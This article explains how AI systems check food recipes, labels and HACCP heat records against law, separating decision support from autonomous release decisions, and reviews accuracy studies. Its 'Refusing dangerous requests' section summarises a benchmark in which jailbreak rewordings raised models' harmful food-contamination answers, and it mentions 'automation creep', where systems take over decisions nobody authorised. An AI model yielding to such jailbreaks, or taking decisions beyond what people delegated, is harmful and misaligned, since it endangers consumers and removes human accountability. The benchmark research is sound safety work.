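# AI in food safety and regulatory compliance: decision support and autonomous decisions

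## What is being assessed, and what separates support from an autonomous decision?

Food law makes the company that sells a food responsible for its safety and for the accuracy of its label, so a manufacturer has to check each product against many rules and scientific findings: which additives it may use and in what amounts, which allergens it must declare, how hot the food has to get and how long it will keep. People have long done this with specifications, spreadsheets and paper logs. Manufacturers, certifiers and food authorities are now starting to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. The software ranges from rule-based systems, which apply fixed written conditions and give the same answer for the same input, to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to read and write language.

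The food business operator is the person or company legally responsible for ensuring that a food business meets food law. An assessor is a person who judges whether a product or process is safe and lawful, and may work for a business, a certifier or an authority. Assessors rely on formulation data (the recipe, with its ingredients, amounts, additives, allergens and supplier specifications) and process data (records of how a factory made the food, such as temperatures, times, acidity and cleaning). When an AI system is used for decision support, a competent person decides each case and uses the system's output as one input among others. An autonomous decision takes effect without a person having decided that case.

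### One curry, from recipe to sale

A hypothetical company makes a chilled chicken korma in a plastic tray. The FSA Science Council's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025), a report by outside experts who advise the UK Food Standards Agency (FSA), lists what the maker of such a multi-ingredient food has to evaluate: chemical and microbial safety, allergens, the ingredients themselves and the label. The evidence comes from toxicology studies, surveillance data, supplier files, records of past incidents and legal limits, and much of it has no common format.

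The first judgements concern the recipe. The developer wants a thickener and a preservative in the sauce, so someone has to check that the law permits each additive in this kind of food and at this amount. Someone also has to decide how far to trust the suppliers, because ground almond is expensive and a dishonest supplier can mix in something cheaper. The Council listed this kind of substitution and false documents about origin among the risks of complex recipes and supply chains.

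The allergens come next. Korma contains milk and almonds, and a bought-in spice paste may contain mustard that the developer did not add separately. The developer can identify these by reading the specifications carefully. Accidental contamination is harder to judge. If the same line filled satay trays in the morning, whether the korma needs a "may contain" warning depends on whether the cleaning was good enough to keep peanut out. According to FSA guidance quoted by Packaging Gateway, such a warning communicates a risk that the business has found in its risk assessment, whereas a "free-from" claim should guarantee that the allergen is absent.

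The label brings all this information together. Errors can occur either in the office, where someone writes the ingredient list, or on the packing line, where each tray must get the right label.

In the factory, the question is whether measurements show that the chicken got hot enough for long enough. A food technologist then sets the shelf life by storing trays at fridge temperature, testing them at intervals and choosing a use-by date with some margin, since a home fridge may be warmer than the laboratory's. Finally, a quality manager compares the finished batch's records with the production plan and signs the batch's release to the supermarket. Until then, the business can stop a bad batch on its own premises, but afterwards it has to recall it.

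New Food's *All Food Standards Agency (FSA) articles*, a trade magazine's running list of news items, includes failures at several of these points. The pie company Pieminister recalled ten varieties because their labels extended the shelf life by a year. The FSA warned people with allergies about imported Dubai-style chocolate on sale without labels, and it recalled several imported Jolly Rancher sweets that contained compounds prohibited in food in the UK. These are quite different mistakes. A simple comparison of dates would probably have caught the error on the pie labels, but checking a manufacturer's recipe file would not help with chocolate that arrives in a shop unlabelled.

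### HACCP, at the cooking kettle

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is the standard method of finding and controlling hazards in a food process. Its international reference text is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022) from Codex Alimentarius, the food standards programme of the United Nations' food and health agencies. The text dates back to 1969, and the 2022 edition added tools for working out which steps in a process are critical. The certification body APCER lists seven principles of HACCP, and the korma's cooking step illustrates them all.

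The business begins with a hazard analysis, which finds that raw chicken can carry salmonella. It then identifies the critical control point, the step where it must control that hazard. Here that step is cooking, because nothing later in the factory would kill the bacteria. The business then sets a critical limit, the measured value that separates acceptable from unacceptable cooking. It might choose 70°C for two minutes at the centre of the thickest piece. For monitoring, probes in the kettle record the temperature throughout. If a reading falls short, the plan prescribes a corrective action. The factory must either cook the batch for longer or set it aside and destroy it, and in both cases find out why the kettle ran cold. The factory keeps records of all this.

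Verification checks that the whole arrangement works in practice. Someone tests the probes against a reference thermometer, reads through past logs and sends finished trays to a laboratory. People easily confuse it with validation, which means showing with evidence that a control does what it is meant to do under real conditions. Validation matters because a factory can monitor a limit faultlessly for years even if the limit is wrong. For the korma, validation would be evidence that 70°C for two minutes, in this kettle and with chicken pieces of this size, kills the salmonella.

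A HACCP plan therefore settles many decisions in advance. When the minimum is 70°C and the probe reads 66°C, nobody needs to debate whether the limit was met. People use judgement to set the limit and to handle cases the plan's writers did not foresee.

### Who does the judging

The food business assesses compliance most often, because it decides on every recipe, label and batch. All other assessors are outside the business and see far less.

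A supermarket will usually want the korma factory to hold a certificate from an independent body. TÜV NORD CERT (2025), for instance, runs a HACCP certification scheme based on the 2022 Codex text. The certifier's auditor works through a list of requirements that covers worker safety and the environment as well as food safety, and that can run to hundreds of questions and checks, according to the Council. The auditor relies on a "data pack" that the business compiles from its own records. One participant in the Council's workshop said that auditors can look at only a small selection of the data.

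The inspector has legal powers that the certifier lacks. In the UK, the inspector is usually an officer of a local council or, for imports, of a port health authority. In slaughterhouses, meat inspectors and official veterinarians examine the carcasses. The Food Standards Agency writes the codes of practice for council enforcement, and it designed the latest update to help councils use their resources where they most benefit public health. *FSA pushes for Big Food data in massive food safety overhaul* (Grylls, 2026) reports that the agency is also developing a new regulatory model with council food teams and businesses, which its Board will review in March 2027 before a public consultation.

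Some ingredients need a market authorisation from the state before anyone may sell them. If the korma maker wanted to replace its chicken with meat grown from cells in a tank, the meat would need this authorisation, and the company developing it would submit a dossier of safety evidence. The Food Standards Agency and Food Standards Scotland have been publishing guidance on what such a dossier should contain. Specialist committees, such as the Food Standards Agency's joint expert group for additives, enzymes and other regulated products, do much of the scientific work. These assessors judge an ingredient once, rather than checking each batch of food made with it, so a mistake affects every product that contains the ingredient.

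### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose the factory cooks 1,800 trays of korma with three temperature probes in the kettle. Two probes show more than 70°C for well over two minutes, but the third stops transmitting forty seconds after reaching 70°C. The HACCP plan doesn't cover probe failure. May the factory release the batch?

An AI system can have four roles in answering that question. The most limited role is only to provide information. The system draws the three temperature curves, marks where one breaks off and shows that probe's repair history beside it. It gives no verdict on the batch, and the quality manager decides after looking at the curves.

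In the next role, the system recommends and a person decides. The screen now shows "hold the batch" with a reason: one probe has less than two minutes of data above the limit. Nothing happens to the trays until the manager accepts or rejects the recommendation. She may well reject it, because she knows the kettle has a stirrer and the sauce was boiling.

A third arrangement lets the system act unless a person objects. The system calculates from the two working probes that the meat near the failed one almost certainly got hot enough too. It schedules the release for four o'clock and messages the manager, and the lorry leaves if she does not answer.

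At the far end, the system releases or blocks the batch on its own, and the manager finds out from a weekly summary. Someone bought the software, set its thresholds and approved its use at this step, but nobody decided whether to release these 1,800 trays.

A system that informs or recommends provides decision support, while one that acts alone makes autonomous decisions. Release by silence, where the product ships unless the manager objects in time, is harder to classify. A person made the decision if the manager opened the record, studied the broken curve and let the deadline pass, but not if she was in a meeting all afternoon and the trays left on the basis of the system's output alone. The log looks the same in both cases unless the software also records whether she opened the file. Without that record, it seems safer to count release by silence as autonomous.

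A manager's signature does not fully establish that a system only supports decisions. A manager who accepts three hundred recommendations a day, spending a few seconds on each, decides in name only, and how many errors such a reviewer catches is an empirical question. The boundary between support and autonomous decisions can also shift over time. Participants in the Council's workshop used the term "automation creep" for slaughterhouse systems that gradually take over decisions without anyone having authorised it.

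The degree of delegation depends on how a business uses a system, and the same software can work at any of the four degrees. A factory might let it block under-heated batches alone but still require a person to release anything. A system can also act alone without AI. Milk pasteurisers have long had a valve that sends under-heated milk back for another pass, with no operator involved. The valve compares one temperature with one limit, so an engineer can test it completely. But a system that infers the temperature at a failed probe from two working ones estimates a temperature instead of measuring it, so the business needs different evidence before relying on it.

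### The Science Council's report

British discussion of where decision support ends and autonomous decisions begin relies heavily on the FSA Science Council's report, which describes itself as the FSA's first formal examination of AI in the food system. The FSA had asked the Council to explore likely uses of AI in food safety and assurance, their benefits and risks, and the consequences for the FSA as a regulator. The terms of reference date from March 2025.

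Much of the material came from a one-day workshop in London on 9 June 2025. The 43 participants came from food businesses, regulators, assurance providers, universities and technology companies, and included people from Nestlé, Aldi, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. The attendance list includes nine members of the Council but no consumer organisation. Each participant discussed two of four case studies in group sessions of 75 minutes. The organisers then invited participants to write down the three issues they thought most important for the FSA.

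The Council had written the case studies in advance, and all four are hypothetical:

- A manufacturer uses language models, maps of the links between ingredients and allergens, and rule-based software to evaluate the safety and labelling of a complex product. The korma would belong here.
- Software compiles the data pack for a certification audit out of spreadsheets, scanned forms and handwritten logs.
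- Cameras and image recognition look for signs of disease in a slaughterhouse.
- Software reads health certificates, invoices and packing lists at a port and flags inconsistencies.

So the report is based on informed opinion about imagined uses and a reading of the literature. Nobody at the workshop measured how often a system was wrong, and the Council acknowledged that evidence from industrial use at scale was limited. The report is therefore a good guide to what experienced people in the British food industry worry about, but it offers little evidence of how well any particular product works. The project's chair, Simon Pearson, declared directorships of two companies that sell AI or robotics for growing crops, and the agency did not consider this an obstacle to his taking part.

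The report has no legal force. Under the FSA Science Council's *Science Council Terms of Reference* (2024), the Council gives the agency independent support, advice and challenge, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the FSA or its Board. The agency replies to the Council's recommendations and may decline them. It answered an earlier report, on impacts beyond food safety, in November 2024, about ten weeks after the Council submitted it. In *Annual Science Update from FSA's Chief Scientific Adviser*, Young (2026) recommended that the agency track and report its response to the Council's proposals, evidently to make that follow-up more systematic.

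New Food, which rates the report the clearest current analysis of AI assurance specific to food, dates it to June 2026, but that appears to be a mistake. The FSA Science Council had announced the report for autumn 2025 on its *Science Council 2025 meetings* page. It prepared and reviewed the text on 23 September 2025, and the published page is dated 28 October 2025. The report's views are therefore about a year old, which matters because the software in this field changes every few months.

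The Council's central advice is that AI "must act only as a decision-support tool", with humans remaining accountable. Under that advice, a system could inform the quality manager about the korma or recommend a hold, but it could not release the batch on its own.

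## How does a system check a recipe and a process record against the rules?

Before software can recommend that a manager hold a batch, it has to compare the product's documents with the written rules. It extracts data from specifications and factory records, then matches the names and units to those in the law. Next it looks for the clauses that cover this kind of food in the country of sale, and applies them. The result is a pass, a fail or "cannot tell", with reasons. An error at any earlier step carries through to the result, which may still look normal.

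No single kind of software does all of this well. The Food Standards Agency Science Council's *Appendix A*, the briefing document for its workshop, predicts that developers will combine several kinds but says little about how each fails. An invented soft drink and an invented cooking record illustrate these failures.

### Reading the documents

A supplier's specification may be a spreadsheet, a PDF or a photograph of a printed form. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of print or handwriting into text, and a language model then picks out the relevant values. Language models improve on the separate templates that programmers used to write for each supplier's form, because a model can treat "preserved with E211, 165 ppm" and "sodium benzoate 0.165 g/l" as the same statement about a drink without being programmed for either wording.

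OCR can misread 165 as 105 if the scan is poor, and a language model can hallucinate a plausible value that appears nowhere in the document. But a blank field may be the most dangerous item on a specification. If a fruit supplier leaves "preservatives" blank, it may have added none, or someone may have forgotten to fill in the field. If software stores the blank as zero, the record no longer shows that the information might be missing.

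Legal text is hard for software to process too. Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008 is the EU's main law on food additives. The European Union's *Consolidated TEXT* (2026), which merges all its amendments into one document, runs to 460 printed pages, many of them tables. The tables use a space to mark thousands and a comma for decimals, so the limit for thaumatin, a flavour enhancer, appears as "0,5" for some drinks. A program that discards commas would store this limit as 5 instead of 0.5. For one modified gum, the column that otherwise holds numbers contains the words "only in energy drinks and in drinks containing fruit juice".

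### Matching names and units

A specification often calls an ingredient by a different name from the one in the law. A knowledge graph handles this by storing facts as links between things. "Sodium benzoate", "E 211" and "benzoate of soda" all link to one substance. That substance belongs to the group "benzoic acid and benzoates", which has a limit in each category of food. Similarly, tahini links to sesame, which links to the list of allergens that a label must declare. The software can follow these links to reach an answer, and a person can follow them to check it.

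These graphs fail mostly because information is missing. If nobody has entered that the korma's spice paste contains mustard, a query for the korma's allergens returns only milk and almonds, with no error message, because the graph looks the same as it would if the paste contained no mustard. A correct graph can also become wrong when a supplier changes a recipe.

Wrong links also cause errors. The law limits the amount of benzoic acid, and 165 mg of sodium benzoate contains about 140 mg of it, while the same amount of potassium benzoate contains only about 126 mg. If someone links the two salts as names for one substance because both are preservatives from the same group, the system could miscalculate the benzoic acid.

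### Finding the right rule

Additive limits depend on the category of food, and several categories in the regulation's Annex II could fit a bottled drink. Flavoured drinks may contain 150 mg of benzoic acid per litre, but that entry excludes dairy-based drinks. The benzoate entry for fruit nectars covers only traditional Swedish and Finnish fruit syrups. Liquid tea concentrates may contain 600 mg of benzoic and sorbic acid together. If the system picks the wrong category, it applies the wrong limit, and doing every later step correctly will not fix the error.

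A machine-learning classifier can suggest a product's category. Developers train it on products that people have already sorted, and it learns which names and ingredients go with which category. For a new product, it returns a category and a score that reflects similarity to past examples, so the score is least useful for unusual products, such as a peach drink made with whey. The classifier also gives no legal reason for its suggestion. Sometimes the correct category is legally unclear, and Article 19 of the regulation provides a formal procedure for deciding whether a particular food belongs to a category. Until someone decides, the system should return "cannot tell".

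Many entries set conditions that must be met before the numerical limit applies. Food Standards Scotland gives the example of sulphites in burger meat, which are permitted up to 450 mg/kg, but only if the meat contains at least 4% vegetables or cereal. The example recipe has 500 g of rusk in a 10 kg batch, or 5%, so sulphites are permitted. With 300 g of rusk, or 3%, no sulphite could be added. A system that checks only the 450 mg/kg limit would pass both recipes.

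This sort of condition suits a rule-based system because a programmer can write it down exactly: if the cereal and vegetable content is at least 4%, compare sulphites with 450 mg/kg, otherwise fail. The seasoning in the example is 1.5% sulphur dioxide, so a program can also calculate that 300 g of seasoning in 10 kg would bring the meat exactly to the limit. If the programmer misunderstood the law or did not foresee a case, fixed rules give the same wrong answer every time.

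The rules also depend on the country of sale. Great Britain kept the EU regulation after Brexit but has its own list of authorisations, which the two British food agencies must maintain under Article 14B, as Food Standards Scotland's *Food Additives Guidance* (2026) notes. A drink sold in both Dublin and Glasgow therefore has to be checked against both the EU and British lists. Additive breaches are also an everyday problem for inspectors. Food Standards Scotland's *Guidance on Grey Market Goods for Local Authorities* (2026) lists flavoured soft drinks among the products that officers most often find with too much of an additive, or with one that the category does not allow. Grey market goods are typically products made for another country and imported outside the manufacturer's channels.

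Rules also expire, though their text can remain in the official document. This July, the EU's legal database still listed the 18 February 2026 version of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008) as current, and that version contains rows that lapsed in 2014. One of them allowed salt to contain up to 10,000 mg/kg of silicates, including the anti-caking agent E 554. Since 1 February 2014, E 554 has had its own row, which covers only salt for treating the surface of ripened cheese. A system that applies the expired row because it misses the end date will approve ordinary table salt containing E 554, which has been unlawful in that salt for more than twelve years.

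A system that relies on one language version of the rules can reproduce the current text faithfully and still be wrong, because that version may contain errors. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/627* (2018) corrected errors in the German version, including in the category for herbs, spices and seasonings. In February 2026, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/340* (2026) corrected some language versions of the additive specifications.

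### A soft drink with two sources of preservative

A company develops a fruit-flavoured soft drink for the EU. The recipe contains 165 mg of sodium benzoate per litre, to stop yeasts and moulds from growing. It also contains a fruit preparation (8% of the drink by weight) that the supplier has preserved with 500 mg of benzoic acid per kilogram.

The drink belongs in category 14.1.4, flavoured drinks, where the limit is 150. A footnote adds that the limit refers to the free acid, so the system has to convert the salt into acid using the molecular weights of the two substances:

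$$165 \times \frac{122.1}{144.1} \approx 140 \text{ mg/l}$$

The company's addition passes on its own, but the fruit preparation contributes another 8% of 500 mg/kg, or 40 mg per kilogram of drink. A litre of soft drink weighs only slightly more than a kilogram, so this is about 40 mg/l. The total is about 180 mg/l, which is over the limit.

A system can easily reach that result for the wrong reason. If it skips the conversion, it compares 165 with 150 and reports a breach, which is correct only by accident because the calculation leaves out the fruit. When the developer corrects the figure to 140, the system wrongly reports a pass because the fruit is still missing.

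The fruit's 40 mg appears to count towards the drink's limit, because Article 11(3) applies maximum levels to the food as marketed unless an entry states otherwise. A possible exception is carry-over, where an additive may be present in a food because a permitted ingredient brought it in. Article 18(1)(a) allows this in a compound food "other than as referred to in Annex II". Read literally, those words exclude the drink, because Annex II has an entry for flavoured drinks. The University of Reading's food law pages instead refer to two tables in Annex II that list foods where carry-over is not permitted. If the exclusion covers only those foods, and flavoured drinks are not among them, the company could argue that the fruit's preservative is lawful in addition to the preservative the company adds itself.

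That argument looks weak. The entry for sulphites in flavoured drinks includes a carry-over allowance of 20 mg for certain drinks containing fruit juice. The entry for benzoates in the same category has no such allowance, although the drafters evidently knew how to write one. Article 18(1)(c) doesn't help either. It lets an ingredient meant solely for use in a compound food contain an additive, but only if the finished food complies.

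A useful report would therefore give the total of 180, the limit of 150, the two sources and the interpretation of Article 18 that the system used. It could add that the drink would meet the limit if the company cut the sodium benzoate to just under 130 mg/l. The company would need shelf-life tests to find out whether the drink would keep until its use-by date with less preservative.

Retrieval-augmented generation suits questions like this one. The system searches a store of legal texts for relevant passages, and a language model then answers from them. The search can still return the wrong passage, and the model can misread the right one, so the Science Council's briefing overstates the method's reliability when it says that it "only generates AI outputs that relate to retrieved" sources.

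In a printed copy of the consolidated regulation, the benzoate limit is on page 340, and the footnote about free acid is on page 344. Developers usually split long documents into short pieces before searching them, so the model may receive the limit without the footnote and compare the drink's figure of 165 directly with the limit of 150.

The European Commission's *Guidance document describing the food categories in Part E of Annex II* (2025) could also mislead the model. It explains that compound foods such as prepared meals may contain, in proportion, all the additives authorised for their components. A search for "preservative carried over from fruit preparation" could easily return that sentence. The model might then wrongly conclude that the drink complies and cite the guidance as support. A person who checks only that the cited document exists would miss the error.

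Two small changes to the supplier's specification could also change the result. If the preservative box is blank and the software stores a zero, the total stays at 140 and the system passes a non-compliant drink, which is a missed breach. If the fruit is cranberry, the fail could be a false alarm, because cranberries contain benzoic acid naturally. According to Food Standards Scotland's *Further compliance considerations*, limits apply only to the amount added, except for sulphites, where they include natural content. Part of the supplier's 500 mg/kg may therefore not count if it came from a laboratory measurement. In both cases, the system should return "cannot tell" and someone should ring the supplier.

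### A heat record, with a good probe and a bad one

The korma factory's critical limit was 70°C for two minutes. In a parliamentary answer, Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's Health Secretary, described research on cook-chill food that had tested beef, chicken and carrots (Hansard, 1989). The researchers concluded that holding the slowest-heating point at 70°C for two minutes was enough to deal with *Listeria monocytogenes*, a dangerous bacterium that can grow in a fridge. Campden BRI, a British food research organisation, describes the same treatment, or an equivalent one, as the recommended minimum for pasteurised chilled foods with a shelf life of more than five days.

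Checking whether a treatment is "equivalent" takes a calculation. Bacteria die more slowly at 68°C than at 70°C, so a longer time can make up for a lower temperature. Food scientists describe this with two numbers. The D-value is the time needed to kill 90% of the bacteria at a given temperature. The z-value is the rise in temperature that makes the killing ten times as fast. *Standardising D and Z values for cooking raw meat* (Horn, Olsen and colleagues, 2015), a report for the New Zealand government, confirms that two minutes at 70°C is the accepted treatment for a "6D" reduction in listeria, which leaves one bacterium in a million. It also gives 7.5°C as the z-value behind the government's recommendations at the time.

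A system can therefore convert every reading into its worth in minutes at 70°C and add up the results:

$$L = \sum 10^{(T-70)/7.5} \times \text{minutes at } T$$

Official tables are based on the same formula. *Use of in-pack pasteurisation*, from the NSW Food Authority in New South Wales, Australia, lists 6 minutes 49 seconds at 66°C and 3 minutes 41 seconds at 68°C as equivalent to two minutes at 70°C, and the formula reproduces both times. Meat & Livestock Australia explains that such tables are calculated by dividing the time needed at a reference temperature by the relative killing rate at the new temperature.

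Suppose the probe in the kettle records one minute each at 66, 68, 69 and 70°C. The chicken then cools so fast that the remaining time hardly counts. The right half of the table shows what actually happened if the probe reads 2°C too high.

| Recorded temperature | Worth in minutes at 70°C | True temperature | True worth in minutes at 70°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66°C | 0.29 | 64°C | 0.16 |
| 68°C | 0.54 | 66°C | 0.29 |
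| 69°C | 0.74 | 67°C | 0.40 |
| 70°C | 1.00 | 68°C | 0.54 |
| Total | 2.57 | | 1.39 |

The batch comfortably exceeds the target of 2 based on the recorded temperatures, but it fails based on the true ones, and about 67 times as many listeria survive as the target allows. Even a probe that reads just over 0.8°C high, rather than 2°C, is enough to make this batch appear to pass when it fails.

The wording of the rule can also reverse the verdict. The chicken spent one minute at 70°C, so a program that requires two minutes at or above 70°C will fail a batch that the equivalence formula passes. Both programs work as written, so somebody has to decide which rule the HACCP plan means and show that the equivalence holds for this food. The standard figure also differs between countries. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Listeria monocytogenes factsheet* gives a core temperature of 75°C, or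 an equivalent combination of time and temperature. A system that stores only the 75°C figure would reject every batch of this korma, however long it cooked at 70°C.

The constants in the formula can also be revised. Horn and colleagues analysed more than 1,300 measurements on raw meat and found that a 6D reduction in listeria takes 2.4 minutes at 70°C. They used a z-value of 6.25. With these values, the four recorded readings add up to 2.3995 minutes against a target of 2.4. The batch fails by about three hundredths of a second, or passes if the program rounds to one decimal place. No sensible manager would release food on that margin, and a well-designed system would report that the result is too close to the target to decide.

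The formula also produces a number for conditions where nobody has shown that it works. For example, it converts five hours at 54°C to the equivalent of 2.2 minutes at 70°C, which appears to pass, although Horn and colleagues make no recommendation for temperatures below 55°C. Without further validation, their values also don't apply to products with more than 30% fat or a pH below 5, or to vacuum-packed or microwaved meat. A programmer has to write these limits into the software as separate rules, because the formula's result doesn't show whether a reading is outside them.

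A unit error can distort the result even more. A sensor set to Fahrenheit records 70°C as 158, and if the system reads that as Celsius, it counts one minute as more than 500 billion minutes. A rule that rejects any reading far above 100°C from an open kettle easily stops this error, but no such rule will catch a two-degree bias, because the readings stay within the normal range.

### Dividing the work

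Current language models can do both of these calculations correctly, but a fixed program is the better choice because it is easier to test. An engineer can run it on thousands of invented drinks and heat records, including those right at the limit, and know that it will treat later batches the same way. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the request or when its developer updates it. The program also costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can read the line of code that produced a fail.

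Language models are much more useful before the calculation starts. They can read an untidy specification, suggest that "fruit prep. (pres. E210)" refers to benzoic acid, and find three candidate clauses in 460 pages. They can also draft the rule that the program will apply. A specialist then needs to check the draft once against the law, including the footnotes, and again when the law changes. The two examples can't show how accurately models do this reading, so it needs to be measured.

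But neither kind of software can detect a false input by itself. The program that returned 2.57 added correctly, and a language model given the same log would find nothing strange in four rising temperatures. Evidence of the fault has to come from elsewhere, such as a reference thermometer or a second probe in the same pot. If the factory knows its probes may be wrong by up to 1°C, the program can subtract a degree from each reading. The total then drops to 1.89, and the batch no longer passes. This protects against errors within that tolerance, but not against a probe that has drifted by two degrees.

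Deliberate falsification is harder still to detect. If a supplier falsely declares that the fruit preparation contains no preservative, the system approves the drink at 140 mg/l. Anomaly detection software, which looks for unusual patterns, can catch careless fraud, such as identical temperature curves for two batches made on different days, but a careful forger will vary the numbers. The Council's briefing mentions blockchains as a way to protect the integrity of supplier data, but these only make entries hard to alter later and don't detect ones that were false from the start. The briefing also mentions DNA tests and chemical fingerprinting, which examine the food itself, though interpreting the results often takes an expert. The drink is a simpler case because a laboratory can measure benzoic acid directly, and one bottle would show about 180 mg/l whatever the supplier had declared.

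## How accurate are these systems, and how can that be shown?

No published test appears to have measured how often AI systems make errors when judging real recipes and process records against food law. The published tests cover narrower or related tasks, such as sorting the clauses of a regulation or refusing to help someone contaminate food. Food companies already use AI despite this gap. Respondents to a survey by the trade publication Food Safety Magazine mostly said they used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot, for tasks that included drafting and revising HACCP plans. EFSA's *Risks of AI Driven HACCP Monitoring in Animal Source Foods* (2026), a set of slides on the European Food Safety Authority's website, states that 38% of EU meat processors apply AI-driven solutions.

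### Sorting the clauses of food law

*An Empirical Study on LLM-based Classification of Requirements-related Provisions in Food-safety Regulations* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) tested whether language models can pick out the sentences of a regulation that matter to designers of monitoring software. For example, a sentence that sets a storage temperature should get the label "temperature", while many other sentences should get no label. The project began with Stratosfy, a company that monitors fridge temperatures for restaurants and supermarkets, whose clients wanted help showing that they comply.

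The researchers labelled 688 sentences from Canadian regulations for training. For the test, two graduate students in computer science labelled 400 other sentences, 350 of them Canadian and 50 American. After training on the labelled sentences, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 87% of the relevant sentences (its detection rate), and 89% of the sentences it picked were relevant (its precision). When it was given only five examples in its instructions instead of this training, its detection rate rose to 97% and its precision fell to 65%.

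With five examples, GPT-4o detected 97% of the relevant sentences, but it picked about 330 of the 400 test sentences, which barely shortens the reading. Since 224 of the 400 were relevant, a program that picked every sentence would have had a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 56%. After training, GPT-4o picked about 220 sentences and overlooked about 29 relevant ones. A compliance team might still prefer the higher detection rate, since overlooking a clause is usually worse than reading one too many.

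The models did worst on rare topics such as pathogens (disease-causing microbes), which appeared in only ten training sentences and four test sentences. BERT, an older kind of language model, scored below 5% on the rare topics, and the GPT models did better but still poorly. The researchers therefore used a keyword search for names such as "E. coli". They report that it found 66% of the pathogen sentences, which is odd because a share of four sentences can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

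Hassani and colleagues had not yet tried their software in a company, and sorting clauses is only an early step towards deciding whether a product complies. After a model correctly marks the benzoate limit as relevant, the check still requires choosing the drink's food category, converting the amount of benzoate salt to the equivalent amount of acid, and counting the preservative in the fruit.

Hassani (2024), in *Enhancing Legal Compliance and Regulation Analysis with Large Language Models*, had already tested models on compliance verdicts, but for data processing agreements, the contracts that EU privacy law requires when one company handles personal data for another. In these early experiments, models given one sentence at a time were right in 30% to 41% of cases. With whole paragraphs, accuracy rose to 63% for GPT-3.5, 69% for Mixtral and 81% for GPT-4. All three models are long out of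 date, so the percentages matter less than the improvement. Accuracy roughly doubled when the models were given the surrounding text, which suggests that separating the benzoate limit from its footnote could cause serious errors.

### Refusing dangerous requests

*Cooking Up Risks* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a different problem. Its benchmark contains 2,124 questions from imaginary users who want to cause harm through food. GPT-5 wrote the questions from 356 rules based on US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

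Twelve models gave at least partly harmful answers to an average of 11.6% of the questions. The researchers then disguised each question with eight kinds of jailbreak, a rewording meant to get past a model's refusals. The average rose to 25.5%, ranging from 7.7% for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B to 50.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All twelve models were weakest on questions about temperature control. Results also depended heavily on the jailbreak, and the average was 60.6% when counting only the one that worked best against each model. Another language model graded the answers, and people checked only some of its grades, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

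The researchers also tested guardrails, separate programs that screen requests before a model answers. Four general-purpose guardrails caught an average of 55.8% of the disguised questions. The researchers trained their own guardrail, FoodGuard-4B, on three of the jailbreaks, and it caught 97.6% of questions that used the other five. But the same process generated its training and test questions, so it might do worse on questions that real people wrote.

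The benchmark measures how well models resist malicious users. Luo and colleagues did not test whether models give unsafe answers to honest questions, such as those a quality manager asks. A model could refuse all 2,124 requests and still wrongly compare 165 mg of sodium benzoate with a limit for the free acid. The benchmark is more relevant to an employee who asks a company's chatbot how to hide a cooling failure.

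### HACCP plans, allergens, labels and additives

In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (February 2026), University of Idaho specialist Verburg-Hamlett graded three documents that GPT-4o had written for a food processor, giving each section up to one point. The supplier questionnaire scored 82.1%, the pest-control programme 86.1% and the internal audit policy 97.7%.

These scores don't reflect how serious the errors were. The pest-control programme placed bait stations along interior walls, although bait belongs only outside the building. Verburg-Hamlett called the inaccuracies in that section critical, but it lost only half a point. Another section lost the same amount for naming the pest-control contractor, which meant the company would have to revise the policy whenever it changed contractors. The supplier questionnaire included a question about whether the supplier controlled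 allergens, but not about which ones the product contained. A korma maker who sent it out unedited might never learn that the spice paste contained mustard.

One person graded one answer to each request, and according to the bulletin, a chatbot's output may differ from one session to the next. An earlier round of tests, in Verburg-Hamlett's *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (2024), included a hazard analysis and also had mixed results. The trade magazine Food in Canada found that AI tools could speed up HACCP work on simple products, but the hazards they listed were generic, and people still had to describe the site and decide which controls were feasible there.

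*Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?* (Konstantinidi, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT and 90 food professionals in Greece rated opinion statements from 1 to 5, such as whether high staff turnover makes HACCP harder. ChatGPT answered in the roles of five professions, with 30 runs for each role. It rated the obstacles and digital readiness higher than the professionals did. Neither the professionals nor ChatGPT had to set a critical limit or decide whether to release a batch, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT would do either well.

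Tests on allergens mostly use kitchen recipes, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers define a correct answer. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) includes an experiment on six allergens with a sample of 8,000 recipes, most of them used for training. An allergen counts as present only if the ingredient list names it, so a system that warned about peanut in a recipe listing "satay paste" would be marked wrong if the list didn't mention peanut. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) covers the harder task of replacing an allergen with something else. The rewritten recipes were worse than ordinary ones, and swapping a single ingredient did not solve the problem. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, a review, describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote 56 meal plans for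 people with food allergies. The plans were generally acceptable, but some errors concerned the allergens themselves.

The scoring method can also make a model look worse than it is. In *The Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Transforming Unstructured Text* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 at identifying the ingredients in recipes, but the test accepted only exact matches, so an answer with a different spelling counted as wrong. Plausible answers can make a model look better than it is. According to *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), models that fill in missing ingredient data tend to return numbers that fit together rather than correct ones. Asking many times and averaging the answers doesn't solve this, so agreement between repeated answers is poor evidence that a figure is correct.

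Most of the available accuracy claims for labeling software come from the companies that sell it. Normec Foodcare advertises "higher accuracy" for its label checker, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels were tested and how many real breaches they contained. TraceGains is more candid in *AI in Food Labeling & Compliance*, which lists errors in AI-generated labels, including wrong rounding and nutrient values that are almost correct but still fail. The list doesn't show how often each error occurs.

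There appears to be no published test of whether AI systems apply additive limits correctly. Researchers could copy the design of *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which concerns the EU's AI Act. In that study, legal experts judged how far each generated sample case complied with the Act, and ten language models then judged the same cases. A food version would need product files, including some where the right verdict is "cannot tell", and verdicts from food lawyers and technologists.

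### Ten thousand recipes

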